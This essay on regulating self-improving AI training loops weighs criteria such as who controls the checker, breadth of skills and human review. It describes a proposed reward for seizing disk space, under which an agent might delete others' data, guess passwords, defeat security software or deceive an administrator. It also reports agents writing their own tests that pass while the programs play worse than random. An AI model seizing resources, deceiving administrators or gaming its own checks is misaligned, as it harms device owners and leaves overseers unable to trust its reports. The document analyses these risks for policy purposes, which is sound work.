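An external measure can be precise and still plainly unsafe. *Generalising from Self-Produced Data* (Alhajir, Dodgson and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a model by rewarding it for the amount of disk space it takes over. The researchers want a reward that has no upper limit, needs no human judgement and is hard to fake. One agent explores the surrounding computers, another plans how to gain space and a third writes the code. An automatic checker then measures whether the available space has grown. The system may delete data locally or on other devices it connects to. Successful strategies become training data, and each obstacle forces the model to learn a new skill. The researchers hope that these "reality tests" will prevent model collapse.

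The design meets the first two premises of the case for exemption. People chose the standard, and anyone can audit a count of free bytes. It fails the third, because improving a narrow measurement can require broad skills. Seizing more space might involve guessing passwords, defeating security software or deceiving an administrator, and the checker would record all of these as progress. Alhajir and colleagues say that in another version, which rewards trading profits, an agent has succeeded if it hacks its owner's other accounts. They call the disk-space version "essentially a predatory operating system" and consider it too ungovernable to sell.

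Supporters of an exemption could answer that no sensible regulator would approve this reward, and that the exemption should cover only harmless standards. But the regulator would then have to judge what the standard encourages and what the system is allowed to interact with, and the exemption would no longer depend on whether the check is external. The same questions arise for unit tests, which can reward a working cyberattack as accurately as a useful program.

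### Four training loops and five criteria

A rule could use other criteria to decide which loops to restrict. The choice of criteria affects how the rule would treat examples such as AlphaZero playing Go, AlphaProof, a general coding model that trains on tests written by people, and an agent that writes its own tests.

In the last example, from *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs to play five Atari games, along with tests for those programs, and revised both for ten rounds. Across seven models and five games, all 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agents' own tests, but 15 did worse than random play in a hidden evaluation. The agents rewrote programs rather than their own parameters, but a developer could easily use the accepted programs as training data.

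| The rule restricts a loop if … | Go player | Theorem prover | General coding model | Atari agent that writes its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model supplies the signal | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Restricted |
| the model can change or choose the checker | Exempt | Exempt | Depends on whether it can reach the tests | Restricted |
| the skills apply to many kinds of work | Exempt | Unclear | Restricted | Exempt |
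| the model gets much better at AI research | Exempt | Unclear | Restricted if the gain is large | Exempt |
| nobody reviews the individual attempts | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |

If the purpose is to control powerful AI, a rule based on the source of the training signal restricts the wrong loop in the last two columns. It exempts a model whose skills are useful in AI research and restricts an agent that often plays Atari worse than chance. The restricted loop is the one whose reported scores deserve the least trust, so the rule would suit a regulation about evidence better than one about capability.

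Who controls the checker is a more useful technical criterion, because it separates tests that a model can edit from tests it can't. Developers can also build this separation into a system. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes one system whose verifier is not among the files it may edit, and another that gives a different actor control of the evaluation criteria.

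Guo, Cao and colleagues tested a version of this safeguard. A fixed audit compared each new program with the old one on hidden games before accepting it, and told the agent only whether the new program had passed. With equal numbers of proposals for each method, average scores on the game Breakout rose from 7.7 without protection to 15.4 with the audit. The average was 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided whether to keep the old program, so most of the improvement came from being able to keep earlier work. The hidden audit also made mistakes. In one run, it rated a new program above the old one even though the real score had fallen from 17.6 to 13.8. Keeping the checker out of the model's reach prevents some failures, but it doesn't make the model less capable, and in this experiment it made the agents better at their task.

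The breadth of the skills a loop trains and the gain in research ability are the criteria closest to the reason for the restrictions, but both are hard to define. Even a skill that looks as narrow as theorem proving can help to verify software or design algorithms. One researcher told Field and colleagues that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Another noted that even a compiler's automatic optimisation could count as some form of self-improvement.

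*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a more exact target. In its model, the danger point comes when a small improvement in research ability produces enough further progress to outweigh the growing difficulty of research, rather than at a particular level of intelligence. In a simplified version, each unit of improvement leads to r further units. If r is 0.5, one unit eventually becomes 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 units. If r is 0.9, it becomes 10, and if r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A Go program contributes almost nothing to r, while a coding model could contribute a great deal. But nobody knows how to measure r reliably inside a company, and when r is near 1, a small error in measuring it greatly changes the predicted total.

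Requiring human review has the opposite problem, because it is easy to state but restricts everything. At one minute per attempt, one person would need about 44 working years to read the 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's run. If a rule required a person to approve only the finished model, all four loops would already comply. In 2024, a consensus statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for no AI system to improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Bodkin and colleagues argue that such approval is meaningless if the people giving it don't understand what they are approving. Conitzer has a similar worry and compares the reviewer to a judge deciding bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If judges hesitate to overrule a simple program on familiar matters, engineers may find it even harder to overrule an AI system that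 argues its successor is safe.

Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose that independent auditors choose an important piece of research, such as a change to a training method, and ask the responsible team to explain it without help from AI. If the team couldn't, work on that piece would stop until it could. The team wouldn't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, which nobody can do well yet. AlphaZero's developers could probably pass by explaining the rules, the search and the training method, even though they couldn't explain every move. For a coding model, the team would need to know what the tests miss and how the model might exploit the gaps. Because the decision would depend on the team's understanding, one company might be allowed to continue while another running the same loop with the same external verifier had to stop.
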